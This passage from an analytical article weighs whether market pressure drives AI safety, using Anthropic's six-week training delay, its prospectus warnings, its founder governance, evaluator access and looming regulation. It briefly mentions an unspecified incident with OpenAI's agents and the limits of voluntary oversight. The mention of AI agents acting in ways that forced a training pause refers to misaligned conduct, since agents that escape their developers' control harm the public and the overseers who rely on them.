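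The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety warnings were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But Brad Gerstner, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw "huge appetite" for their shares.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained models that advance the frontier to help build their successors, except on safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January.

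Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week delay costs just under $800 million in sales. The harm to its competitive position may be greater. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies lead China's.

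Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. This second group was about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models.

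Much of this work protects Anthropic's own property. Its model weights are very valuable, and a competitor who stole them would save the cost of training. Careful companies guard their most valuable assets, so this part of the delay is what we would expect if the market argument is right. The public also benefits, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model to protect the model's weights from theft. This is probably the same delay that Amodei later presented, in his essay of 30 November, as a step towards pacing. If so, his essay gave a more public-spirited account of a decision that the company had first described as a security measure. The two purposes are compatible, but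 the overlap makes it harder to tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have accepted purely for other people's benefit.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile, and we can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other news using one day's price. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposal for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

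### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Shareholders who lose money may sue a company that left a danger out of its prospectus, so the warnings there tend to be long and gloomy. For the same reason, executives choose the hopeful statements in a prospectus more carefully than they would on a conference stage.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talented staff and safety. It added that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni (2026) reported these passages in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, and noted that safety work had used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research in a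 sample week in July.

Anthropic wrote that building safe systems is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Daniela Amodei made the same argument, but here the company presents it as a belief about the future and admits that it can't yet show the returns. Anthropic probably knows more than any other firm about whether customers will pay for safety, and if it had clear figures, it would have been glad to show them to investors.

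Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also warned that too little caution might force it to withdraw, retrain or modify models already on sale "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that an accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" against all of them. Anthropic alone would bear the losses from its own delay, while its rivals would also benefit from a safer industry.

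Some of Anthropic's commitments make delay more expensive. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. It can use idle chips to serve customers, but during a long pause it would still be paying for capacity rented for growth. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He concluded that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would not limit its pace unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay suggests that he was slightly too pessimistic, although a 14-day wait hardly threatens the plan.

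Ordinary shareholders couldn't stop Amodei from delaying a model. A single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who will keep the authority to slow or stop work on the next model once Anthropic is a public company. For now, the founders largely hold that authority. This makes Anthropic a weaker test of the market argument, because its founders deliberately built it to resist some market pressures.

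### Competing for staff, and admitting evaluators

Amodei believes in a different kind of market pressure, a "race to the top" that works through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

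Recruitment could explain some voluntary safety work better than customer demand does. Few people can train a frontier model, and they can choose their employer, so developers have to listen to them. In thezvi, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters. Recruitment also rewards only the practices that researchers care about, and it did not lead any of these companies to isolate its hacking tests properly.

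The race to the top has moved fastest on embedded evaluators. After Amodei promised in September to give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, OpenAI matched the commitment almost at once. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of Amodei's essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the listing to a plan that is far too weak. The listing does not explain why OpenAI followed, since OpenAI had decided against one. Both companies were under pressure from their staff, the press and Congress after the attack on Hugging Face.

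Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators. It let METR researchers examine internal data and interview employees, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer trying to look cautious wouldn't choose to publicize that estimate, so the access had some substance. Mowshowitz complains, however, that the companies are not giving the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and access is expensive and annoying to provide.

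Evaluators may do the most good by checking the companies' explanations. Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. That is hard for outsiders to assess, but someone with access to Anthropic's internal plans could investigate. Under the voluntary scheme, evaluators can report what they find, but they cannot stop a training run, and a company can end the arrangement.

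### Precautions under the threat of a law

Accelerationists can fairly say that the companies moved faster than Congress. OpenAI paused training within weeks of discovering what its agents had done, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Anthropic's founders delayed a model without being ordered to. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected in Freedom Bunker to Amodei's request for a law. He argued that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

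But the companies took these precautions while governments were threatening to impose them. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. By November, Democrats were about to take over Congress with plans for AI laws. The threat of regulation gives a developer a reason to be careful, or at least to look careful, even if no customer asks. So the precautions of 2026 do not show what companies would do if they expected no regulation.

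Early 2025 comes closer to that condition, and the precautions then were a three-day correction and a delay of about a week. Those precautions can't settle the question either, because the models were weaker and gave developers less to worry about. The threat of a law can't explain everything in 2026, since companies facing the same threat behaved differently. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although one of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Anthropic was also inconsistent, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to list their shares within one fortnight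 in June.

Safety advocates therefore think companies acted late, unevenly, and mostly after accidents. They can also quote Amodei, who writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to Diario TI, he describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants compliance to be compulsory because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Amodei has an interest in binding his rivals, which is a reason to be cautious about the law he proposes. That interest doesn't weaken his point that voluntary steps may not be permanent, since Anthropic has already withdrawn one pledge because its competitors were too close.
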